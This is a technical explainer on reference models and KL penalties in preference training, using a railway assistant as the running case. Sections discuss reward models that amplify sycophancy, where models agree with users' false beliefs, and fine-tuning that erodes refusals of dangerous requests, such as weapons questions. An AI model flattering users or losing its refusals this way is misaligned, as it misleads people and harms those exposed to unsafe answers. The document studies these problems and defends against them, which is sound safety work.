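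They conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. When DPO started from the SFT model instead of the raw base model, the average change in bias was smaller in four of the six tests, and the spread was smaller in all six. But DPO on a raw base model has to teach it to answer at all, which may disturb many unrelated probabilities, so large, erratic changes don't show that its biases are easy to correct. The starting checkpoint and the reference also changed together, so the tests can't separate their effects. For the railway, it is safer to assume that a stereotype still present after SFT will probably remain after DPO, so the bias audit should cover the SFT checkpoint before the team freezes it.

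### How a minority preference disappears

Suppose 70% of the railway's engineers prefer a short checklist and 30% a full explanation, and the team wants the assistant's answers to match that split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard training generally won't achieve this, even with a reward model that captures the engineers' preferences perfectly.

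A perfect reward model would score the checklist higher by ln(70/30), about 0.85. At β = 1, training multiplies the reference's odds of producing the checklist by 70/30. If those odds are 80 to 20, the trained model's odds are (70 × 80) to (30 × 20), or about 90 to 10. The table gives the share of full explanations for several references at β = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Reference, checklist : explanation | Explanations at β = 1 | Explanations at β = 0.1 |
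|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 30% | 0.02% |
| 80 : 20 | 9.7% | 0.005% |
| 99 : 1 | 0.4% | 0.0002% |
| 20 : 80 | 63% | 0.08% |

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse: a very one-sided reference all but eliminates the minority's choice. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of the same family doesn't prevent this. The last column shows that at the small values of β most teams use, the minority's choice vanishes even with a balanced reference, because a weak penalty lets a modest majority in the reward take nearly all the probability. A biased reference is the main cause only when β is fairly large.

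In tests on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference very often gave one of two sampled answers almost all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. This is weaker evidence of lost opinions than it seems because, as Xiao and colleagues note, longer texts have much lower probabilities, so the imbalance may come from length. The reference can also retain an opinion across many wordings, each of them improbable.

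The proposed remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, −log π(y|x). The best policy is then proportional to exp(r), which reproduces the 70:30 preference split exactly. Used alone, the entropy reward made OPT-1.3B write gibberish, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard training. The working version therefore applies the entropy reward only to answers whose probability under the reference is above a threshold, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest.

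This version reduced the average divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. For Llama at β = 1, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, which is odd for a method meant to preserve minority choices. The reference still determines which answers count as natural language, so a view to which it assigns very low probability gets little protection.

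The railway would want the assistant to match the proportions of its engineers' preferences only on matters of taste. If 30% of the engineers preferred an unsafe shortcut, an assistant that recommended it 30% of the time would be a failure.

### Is a base model the neutral choice?

A base model has had no preference training, so it is a somewhat neutral reference, at least for flattery and variety. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a penalty for drifting from a varied initial model kept solutions varied on the PantryPlan task, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. On another task, MathIR, success with the same penalty fell to 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed earlier solutions. More variety also isn't always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models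 are more varied than the text they should resemble.

Pretraining appears to shape a model's cognitive biases more than instruction tuning does. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction data, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases, such as changing a decision when the same facts are worded differently. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly the models form groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlap a lot, but the pattern recurred in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

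Base models also differ in what they favour. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested models with a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Llama models leaned towards words such as "freedom" and Gemma models towards words such as "love", and the pretrained versions showed similar differences. Some base models are also influenced by chat training. For example, Alibaba used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write part of it.

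The railway's three candidates all come from one base model, so they probably share its stereotypes to some degree. Choosing the base version would avoid the habits that chat training added, but it wouldn't remove what the model learned in pretraining.

### Separating the reference's bias from the reward's

One objection is that the reward model often has the larger bias, so a better reference would fix only the smaller problem. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give good evidence in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that reward bias is common. For each question in which a user suggested a false answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions.

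They then used best-of-N sampling to test whether this gap predicts behaviour. As N grew, agreement rose on the questions where the reward favoured it and fell on the others. Their theory also explains what the reference contributes. If the reference agrees with the false belief with probability p, the ideal trained model's probability of agreeing changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference's agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all its answers. The reward determines the direction of the change, and the reference limits its size. If m₁ is three times m₀, a reference that agrees 1% of the time produces a model that agrees 3% of the time. One that agrees 30% of the time produces a model that agrees 56% of the time.

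A team can separate the reference's bias from the reward's by training at two values of β, because the reward's contribution to the log-odds is proportional to 1/β and the reference's is constant. Suppose the trained model prefers a shortcut by 5.4:1 at β = 0.1 and by 3.3:1 at β = 0.2, which gives log-odds of 1.69 and 1.19. A line through these points, plotted against 1/β, reaches 0.69 at 1/β = 0, so the reference's odds were 2:1. The line's slope gives a reward gap of 0.1 in favour of the shortcut. This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, and real training falls short of it, so the team should check the results against the reference's odds before training and the reward model's scores on a fixed set of answers. If they disagree, the training process may have added a bias.

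The reference and the reward model aren't fully independent sources of bias, because a reward model usually starts from a language model too. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data and needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to close the gap between them on the values they tested. Even then, a gap remained between Qwen and the other two. The railway has only a few thousand comparisons. If it builds its reward model from the same base as its reference, the two may well share a bias, which training would then amplify.

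The reference can also bias the reward through the answers it writes for comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct overwhelmingly reflected self-expression values, which skewed the preferences people could state by choosing among them. Changing the reference after collecting the comparisons wouldn't remove this bias. The railway could reduce it by having its engineers compare answers from all three candidates.

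None of these experiments changes only the reference. Liu and colleagues did, but they measured general chat ability, not social bias. Repeating their runs with the dialect test would show directly how much of a stereotype comes from the reference, since the starting checkpoint and the preference data would stay the same.

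## Where the penalty is measured and what is forgotten elsewhere

The trainer computes the KL penalty only on the training prompts. A reference that refuses dangerous requests therefore does not directly preserve refusals of dangerous requests that are absent from those prompts.

Suppose the railway also trains its chat model to answer customers' billing questions, with the original chat model as the reference. After training, the new model matches the reference exactly on every billing question. When asked how to build a weapon, the reference refuses 98% of the time and the new model only 30%. The divergence on that prompt is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.98) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.02) ≈ 2.13, but the penalty is zero because it is averaged only over billing questions. This change can happen even though the objective didn't reward it, because the same weights produce the answers to every prompt and can shift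 in many ways that leave the billing answers unchanged.

The odds rule also describes the optimum only on prompts that training covers. If a model stored its answers to each prompt separately, training would leave its answers to all uncovered prompts as they were in the starting checkpoint, whatever the reference. So if the railway starts from its domain copy and anchors to the chat model, refusals that the copy has lost may not come back on requests outside the training set.

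A real network generalises, so a penalty can give some protection beyond the data it is measured on, but a team has to test for this. A penalty on the training data protected answers to unrelated questions in experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, but gave almost no protection against attacks in experiments by Bach and colleagues.

### A bound that depends on old prompts

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove how much an old ability can suffer. If the rewards on an old task span a range B, the average reward on that task can change by at most

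B × √( KL_old / 2 )

where KL_old is the divergence of the old model from the new one over whole answers, averaged over the old task's prompts. For a refusal rate, B is 1. A divergence of 0.02 on dangerous requests then limits the fall to 10 percentage points. In the weapons example, the divergence in this direction is 1.09, which allows a fall of 74 points, and the actual fall was 68. At a divergence of 2 or more, the bound guarantees nothing.

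This bound does not include the divergence on new prompts. Luo and colleagues argue that this divergence can substitute for KL_old only when the new prompts are close enough to the old ones. Prompts about signalling faults and requests for weapons are too different to meet that condition.

### Constraining weights, constraining outputs and replaying data

Research on continual learning, which studies how a network can learn new tasks without losing old ones, offers several ways to protect abilities that the new data doesn't exercise. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, distinguish methods that limit changes to the weights from methods that limit changes to the outputs. (Others preserve internal features, as the feature penalty tested by Kaczér and colleagues does.)

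Elastic weight consolidation is the best-known constraint on weights. It adds the cost

½ Σ F_k (θ_k − θ̃_k)²

where θ̃_k is the value of weight k after the old task and θ_k its current value. F_k, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old task's output probabilities are to that weight. If one weight has an F of 100 and another an F of 0.01, moving each by 0.1 costs 0.5 for the first and 0.00005 for the second.

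Learning without forgetting constrains outputs instead. It records the old network's predictions and penalises the new network for departing from them. The original version, for image classifiers, recorded those predictions on the new task's images, so it measured drift on new-task data, as the ordinary KL penalty does.

A third approach, replay, trains the model on old examples again, as Alssum and colleagues did with stored safety examples. It needs both the old prompts and acceptable answers to them.

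A KL penalty on old-task prompts constrains the model's outputs. Like replay, it uses old prompts, but nobody has to write answers because the frozen reference supplies the probabilities. The penalty is closely related to elastic weight consolidation. KL_old reaches its minimum of zero when the new weights equal the old ones, so for small changes in the weights it grows with the square of the change. Luo and colleagues show that the coefficients of that square are the Fisher information on the old task. Ignoring interactions between weights gives the formula above, so the weight constraint approximates the output constraint. The weight constraint is useful when the old prompts are no longer available, but it is less reliable once the weights have moved far.

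### Gradient surgery on alignment prompts

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that fine-tunes a chat model on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. The company keeps a small set of alignment prompts, mostly harmful requests, and penalises the new model for diverging from the original chat model on those prompts.

Training then has two gradients, g for the customer's task and a for the alignment penalty. If they point in conflicting directions (g · a < 0), SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of g:

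g′ = g − ( g · a / ‖a‖² ) a

For example, if g is (3, −1) and a is (0, 1), then g′ is (3, 0). The model still learns along the first direction, but the customer's data no longer pushes it against the second. The trainer then adds the alignment gradient to g′ and updates the weights.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of film-review sentiment, some of which they replaced with harmful answers, and used 100 alignment examples. With 20% harmful data, plain fine-tuning produced unsafe answers to 54.1% of harmful test requests. Mixing refusal examples into the data reduced this to 32.7%. Projection reduced it to 11.7% with an ordinary imitation loss on the refusals and to 4.4% with the KL penalty, so both parts of the method helped. Sentiment accuracy fell by less than one point. The KL version used nearly four times as much memory and time as plain fine-tuning, partly because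 of the extra pass through the reference.

The reference made the largest difference when alignment data was scarce. With ten alignment examples and 10% harmful data, 4.6% of the KL version's answers were unsafe, compared with 31.5% of the imitation version's. An imitation loss trains the model only on the tokens of one refusal, while the KL penalty uses the reference's probabilities for every possible next token.

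The projection matters less when a team's data is sound. On harmless sentiment data, the two gradients were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. The similarity fell to −0.05 when 25% of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. At 5% harmful data, mixing in refusals did as well as SafeGrad (3.1% against 3.3%). The railway could therefore start with the penalty on old prompts and add the projection if it finds that the gradients conflict.

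These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a new domain. The alignment examples, the harmful training data and the test requests all came from versions of the same dataset, BeaverTails. Ten examples were enough to protect against familiar kinds of requests, but this doesn't show that they would protect against a disguised request to falsify a signal.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less than SFT?

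If the training method also affects how much a model forgets, a team might need fewer old prompts. Two papers from 2025 found that models forget far less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. Luo and colleagues dispute that models trained with reinforcement learning are safe from forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They ran reinforcement learning and SFT with dozens of settings each, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on six general benchmarks stayed almost level as the model improved at its new task. SFT reached similar new-task scores only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics. None of the reinforcement-learning runs on language models used a KL penalty.

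A much smaller experiment explains why. A network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Reinforcement learning let the network keep whichever even labels it already favoured, while SFT could force it to label every even image "0", a much larger change. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about pictures of clothing. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

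Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for an idealised policy and a right-or-wrong reward, that reinforcement learning without a penalty ends at the fully correct policy closest to where it started. The odds rule gives the same result as β approaches zero. SFT can also reach this policy with suitable labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the digit labels to stay as close as possible to the original network, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

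*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The target task was instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). It measured forgetting as the average drop on the other tasks, which included two sets of safety prompts. SFT trained the models to imitate correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reinforcement-learning method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each sampled answer's reward with the average for its group. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

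| Model and target | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Forgetting depended on whose answers the model learned from, not on the KL penalty. Setting β to 0 instead of 0.05 gave much the same trade-off, except for the Llama models on IFEval. Lambert explains that SFT takes its samples from the target distribution, while reinforcement learning takes them from the model itself. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new ones at the start of each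 epoch. On-policy distillation also uses answers that the model writes during training.

These averages combine refusals with mathematics and other skills, so they don't show how many refusals remained. The target tasks were also fairly close to what chat models already do. In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting as the new target moved further away.

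Luo and colleagues looked for such distant targets. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which accept images and text, on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, geometry and other mathematics, visual puzzles, and financial charts. They chose tasks on which the models initially scored poorly and that were unlikely to be in the pretraining data. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy, measured on each task right after training on it and again on all five at the end.

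| Method | Right after each task | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, penalty on current prompts | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO (a later variant) | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO (their method) | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused forgetting, with losses of 6 to 14 points, but SFT caused a loss of more than 22. The ordinary penalty reduced the loss here from 10.9 points to 6.5, although Luo and colleagues say that it fails to mitigate forgetting. Their case is stronger on the 2-billion-parameter model, where the penalty also reduced forgetting but held back learning so much that final accuracy was 42.3% with it and 44.3% without it.

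Luo and colleagues' own method, continual policy optimization (CPO), constrains weights and needs no old prompts. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises later changes to them. Marking the same number of weights at random gave a final accuracy of only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters. A railway might try this with a public chat model by comparing its weights with those of the base model, but Luo and colleagues didn't test refusals or changes made by a chat model's original developer.

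The three papers conflict less than their titles suggest. All of them found that SFT on another model's answers causes more forgetting. Luo and colleagues say that *RL's Razor* partly credits the KL penalty, but in that paper Shenfeld and colleagues only measured the divergence and did not use it in training. A model that learns from its own samples stays close to where it started, which limits damage everywhere, including on prompts nobody tests. This protection weakens when the new task is far from what the model already does or when the model learns many tasks in sequence.

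The divergence on new prompts is also a less general warning sign than the 96% figure implies, because that figure comes from one fixed pair of tasks. Across their models, methods and target tasks, Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. After training on MMLU, for example, one small Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points, while another version had a higher divergence, 9.2, but a smaller drop, 11.9 points. A team can use the divergence to compare two runs on the same data, but not to determine how many refusals are left.

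### Preserving only the reference's correct answers

A penalty on old prompts also preserves the reference's mistakes on those prompts. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a narrower penalty, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL). The paper splits the full divergence into three parts: the change in how often the model is correct, the change in how it divides probability among correct answers, and the change in how it divides probability among incorrect answers. CoKL penalizes only the second part.

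The argument for dropping the rest is that an imperfect reference holds the model below full correctness. If the reference is correct with probability q and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, the ordinary penalty leads to a best possible correctness of

σ( ln( q / (1 − q) ) + 1/β )

This limit comes from applying the odds rule to two groups of answers. It is always below 1, by an amount that depends on β. With q at 1%, as for the chat reference in the interlocking example, the limit is 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.5% at β = 0.1. When the reference has reasonable coverage and β is small, the flaw is too small to matter.

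The reference policy first answers a separate set of old prompts, and an automatic checker keeps the correct answers. Training raises the probability of those answers and subtracts a similar term for the new model's own correct answers, so that it constrains only the proportions among correct answers.

The main test trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. On the paper's scale for mathematics, 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training with no penalty. CoKL retained 72, 75 and 46 on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A full penalty with the reference first in the KL term retained 71, 73 and 45, so CoKL's narrower penalty did little more to preserve mathematics. It did help the models learn chat, by 2 to 8 points on a similar scale. The full penalty in the usual order did much worse on the two larger models. The scale exaggerates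 differences wherever training without a penalty had done little damage, which makes the score of −340 on the largest model look worse than it is.

CoKL suits mathematics better than safety. On a dangerous request, the correct answers are refusals, and CoKL preserves their wording but doesn't directly preserve how often the model refuses. The practical version adds some pressure towards refusing when none of the new model's sampled answers is a refusal. But if the refusal rate falls from 98% to 50% and the trainer samples eight answers per prompt, all eight will lack a refusal only 0.4% of the time. A railway that used CoKL on dangerous requests would also need to reward refusing them.

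### Preparing the chat model for later fine-tuning

All these methods depend on whoever does the later training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) instead try to train the chat model itself so that it forgets less during later fine-tuning. Their method, FRPO (fine-tuning robust policy optimization), assumes that later fine-tuning will produce a model within a certain average KL divergence of the one being trained, and maximises the lowest average reward among all models in that range.

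For a fixed setting λ, this amounts to replacing the average reward with

−λ ln E[ exp( −r/λ ) ]

which gives extra weight to bad answers. Suppose one model always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 in 95% of its answers and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.95. At λ = 0.2, however, the formula gives it only 0.58, against 0.9 for the first. A few bad answers count heavily because later training could easily make them common. The usual KL penalty towards an earlier reference remains in the objective.

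Sabbaghi and colleagues used either FRPO or GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen2.5 chat models on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics or general instructions. The FRPO models kept more of their refusals than the GRPO models. Both groups learned the mathematics about equally well, with the Mistral versions scoring 56.2% and 55.5%.

The method also worked for a skill other than safety. Two versions of a mathematics model scored 73.0% before fine-tuning on code. Afterwards, the GRPO version scored 42.3% and the FRPO version 64.5%, though their coding scores were almost identical. The FRPO version used λ = 2, the best setting tried. At λ = 10 it scored only 44.5%. The best λ for safety was 0.2, because safety rewards varied much less.

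The railway can't ask a public model's developer to do this, but it could run the safety stage itself on the chat model before any domain training, as Sabbaghi and colleagues did. The resulting model could be both the starting checkpoint and the reference. The durability of its safety training would still depend on the prompts used in that stage, which should include some dangerous signalling requests.

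### Which old prompts each reference needs

Once old prompts are part of training, the penalty on them can have its own weight. The objective becomes

E_new[ r − β_new · KL ] − β_old · E_old[ KL ]

where E_new is the average over signalling prompts and E_old the average over old ones. SafeGrad is the case where β_new is zero. The trainer should report the two divergences separately. If 1% of all prompts were weapons questions with the shift described at the start, they would add only 0.02 to a combined average.

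With a chat reference, the old prompts should include general harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and ordinary conversation. Using two weights eases a conflict that a single β can't resolve, because a small β_new lets the model learn rules that contradict the chat model while a larger β_old protects the chat model's refusals. Ordinary computer-repair questions are also worth adding, because they may stop the model from telling someone with a frozen laptop to call the signaller first. Dangerous signalling requests belong in the set only if the chat model refuses them reliably. Otherwise the penalty would preserve the chat model's tendency to comply, and the model being trained needs a reward for refusing those requests instead.

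A base model is worth preserving mainly for its breadth, so when it is the reference, the old prompts should be openings of many kinds of ordinary text. Including harmful requests helps little, because the penalty would pull the new model towards the base model's unreliable behaviour on them. The new model has to learn to refuse from the reward or from example answers.

With a domain-adapted reference, the signalling prompts already measure the penalty where the reference is strongest. They don't cover general conversation or subjects from earlier rounds of adaptation, such as rolling stock. Adding harmful requests before repairing the checkpoint would be counterproductive, because the penalty would keep the new model close to a checkpoint that has lost refusals. The railway could repair the checkpoint first, or use the original chat model as the reference for harmful requests only.

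Whichever reference it chooses, the railway should keep part of its list of dangerous requests out of training. A low divergence on the requests in the penalty shows that the model has stayed close to the reference on those requests. The railway needs the held-out requests to test whether the penalty also protects the model's behavior on requests it doesn't include.

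## Combining a domain model with a chat model

The railway's own copy has learned the content of the manuals, while the public chat model has learned how to talk to people and when to refuse. A team can try to keep both sets of abilities without using either model as the only reference. It can train the model on the domain and then pull it back towards the chat version, or add the two models' weight changes together. It can also replace the single fixed reference with two references, or with one that changes during training.

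### Training on the domain, then returning to the chat model

On-policy distillation trains a model, the student, on answers it has just written. A fixed teacher model computes the probability of each token in those answers, and training minimises

E[ Σ_t ( log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ]

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. This is the usual KL penalty without a reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes it as a "one-line change" to reinforcement-learning code that already has a penalty, since only the model in the penalty has to be swapped.

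Without a reward, the training objective is optimal when the model matches its teacher, the chat model. If distillation succeeded completely on every prompt, the railway's copy would turn back into the chat model and lose what it learned from the manuals. The method therefore depends on prompts that elicit chat behaviour without drawing on domain knowledge.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, trained an assistant for its internal documents, starting from the open chat model Qwen3-8B. It measured how many questions about the documents the model answered correctly and how well it followed instructions on IFEval. Training on the documents alone more than doubled the document score and nearly halved the IFEval score. The company then mixed in chat data, using prompts from the public Tulu 3 collection and answers from Qwen3-8B itself. At least 30% chat data preserved most of the instruction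 following, but no proportion preserved all of it. Training only a small adapter taught the model less about the documents and still damaged its instruction following.

In the last step, the original Qwen3-8B became the teacher. The student answered Tulu 3 prompts, which were unrelated to the company's documents.

| Model | Document questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
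| after documents only | 43% | 45% |
| after 70% documents, 30% chat data | 36% | 79% |
| the 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Mixed training had lowered the instruction-following score by six points, and distillation recovered four of them. The score on document questions also rose by five points, although the distillation stage contained no documents. Perhaps a model that follows instructions better also makes better use of its knowledge.

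The distilled model started from the 70/30 mix, so the experiment doesn't show whether distillation could have worked on the documents-only model. The experiment also didn't test safety. Refusals may return along with instruction following, but that probably depends on whether the prompts include requests that the teacher would refuse.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on refusals. Guo, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to write database queries, with 1,500 harmful examples mixed into the data. They then repaired each model using two teachers, the original chat model for harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model for database prompts. With each model's own chat format, the rate of harmful answers fell from 62.1% to 2.4% on Llama 2, from 61.6% to 7.9% on Qwen2.5 and from 63.3% to 5.3% on Gemma 2. Accuracy on database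 queries changed by less than two points. When the repair and the test both used a bare prompt format, the rates of harmful answers after repair remained higher, at 28.3%, 22.6% and 11.6%, partly because two of the original models also refuse far less in that format.

Despite the paper's title, its printed algorithm trains on stored examples instead of the student's own answers. The result supports using a different teacher for each kind of prompt, but it provides little evidence about on-policy sampling. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tests on-policy sampling more directly. It distilled a model whose pretraining had included safety data into an ordinary model of the same size, then fine-tuned the student on school mathematics. Fine-tuning raised attack success less when the student had learned from its own answers than when it had learned from the teacher's. In *Reducing the Safety Tax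 in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the student with safety guidance added to its prompt. Training on the student's own answers gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on stored ones.

### When distillation fails

Distilling a model from an old checkpoint can erase everything it has gained since. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and distilled it from its own earlier checkpoint, using mathematics prompts. Its scores returned almost exactly to their level before reinforcement learning. Distilling from a larger teacher in the same family lowered its scores to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

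The company-documents experiment used different prompts. The old checkpoint was the teacher on general chat prompts, which were unrelated to the new knowledge. If the railway included fault reports in its distillation prompts, the chat model would overwrite what the domain model had learned from the manuals.

Li, Zuo and colleagues also found that a good teacher can fail if its style of reasoning is too different from the student's. They distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter base model from two teachers of similar ability, a chat model and a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The second helped more. In runs that worked, the student and teacher increasingly agreed on the most likely next tokens, with the overlap rising from about 72% to over 91% in one case, while in failed runs it hardly changed. Fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before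 distillation largely solved the problem. This matters for the railway because its copy comes from the base model and has had no chat training, whereas Thinking Machines Lab's student began as the same chat model that later taught it. The railway should probably do some SFT on the chat model's answers first.

Training also works less well with long answers. Limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while at 10,000 and 15,000 tokens training broke down late in the run, starting at the ends of the answers. As a student's answer gets longer, it becomes less like what the teacher would write. Having the teacher take over after 1,000 tokens gave accuracy 37 percentage points higher than letting the student continue, but after 16,000 tokens the difference was only two points.

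Something similar happens with refusals, possibly much earlier in the answer. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that the teacher's guidance collapses once a student's answer has begun unsafely. This fits a finding by Qi and colleagues (2025), cited by Guo, Ma and colleagues, that safety alignment is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. If the railway's copy starts by complying with a dangerous request, the chat model may give high probability to the rest of the answer, so the useful signal is concentrated in the opening.

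### Adding the weight changes

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after a stage of training and before it. If a domain model and a chat model come from the same base, a team can add both differences to the base weights:

θ_new = θ_base + (θ_domain − θ_base) + (θ_chat − θ_base)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the domain model and 0.48 in the chat model. The new weight is 0.50 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.51. The calculation takes minutes and needs no training data. The railway already has all three models.

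Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used this method to build chat models for new languages. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference between Meta's chat model and the base model. The table compares this method with the usual ones. GPT-4 scored quality out of 10. The share of unsafe answers is an average over seven kinds of safety prompt, and the last column gives the share of answers to those prompts that were in Chinese.

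| Model | Quality | Unsafe answers | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, then Chinese pretraining and SFT | 6.13 | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Chat model, then Chinese pretraining and SFT | 6.46 | 7.9% | 99.9% |
| Base, then Chinese pretraining, plus chat vector | 7.03 | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Base, then Chinese pretraining and SFT, plus chat vector | 7.37 | 3.4% | 100% |

Adding the chat vector at the end worked better than training the chat model further, which suggests that the extra training made the model lose some of its original behaviour. SFT and the vector also complemented each other.

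Adding the vector transfers the chat model's habits as well as its refusals. On a different Chinese model without SFT, only 20.9% of answers to safety prompts were in Chinese after the vector was added, and most of the rest were presumably in English. Halving the vector brought the answers back to Chinese, but unsafe answers to prompts about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. On the version with SFT, half the vector was enough to keep answers safe and in Chinese. English replies are easy to notice, but other habits may not be. If the railway's chat model tends to recommend a restart first, the vector could bring that habit back into the domain copy, and nobody would see it without testing for it.

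Huang, Li and colleagues also report that the vector preserved knowledge, but their test can't show this because the model scored close to chance both times. Its accuracy on a set of four-choice Chinese exam questions was 25.9% before adding the vector and 26.9% after, and guessing would give 25%.

#### Medicine and finance

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) applies the same sum, which it calls MergeAlign, to specialist fields. The domain experts were versions of Llama 3 8B trained on medicine and finance, and the chat model was Llama 3 Instruct. For comparison, the paper also trains the experts with ORPO or DPO, using adapters, on 7,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The domain scores below are averages over five benchmarks in each field, and the safety scores are the share of safe answers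 to 659 hostile prompts.

| Model | Medicine score | Medicine safety | Finance score | Finance safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 61.4 | 29.7% | 74.5 | 53.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 58.1 | 98.8% | 70.8 | 98.8% |
| Expert after ORPO | 59.8 | 45.8% | 74.1 | 49.6% |
| Expert after DPO | 59.5 | 39.6% | 70.4 | 35.1% |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3% | 74.1 | 97.9% |

The merged models were almost as safe as the chat model and almost as good in their fields as the experts. ORPO helped the medical expert somewhat but didn't help the financial one on this test. DPO made the financial expert less safe. The training library's default would have made the expert itself DPO's reference policy, and that expert already answered nearly half of the hostile prompts unsafely.

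The comparison is uneven, though, because the chat model's weights contain all of Meta's post-training, while the experts' preference training used only 7,000 pairs. When ORPO updated all the medical expert's weights instead of an adapter, safe answers on a second test rose from 81.5% to 89.6%, and the medical score fell by about one point. The merge reached 99.7% on that test. The results therefore show that merging in an already aligned chat model is effective and takes little compute, but they don't show that preference training is weak.

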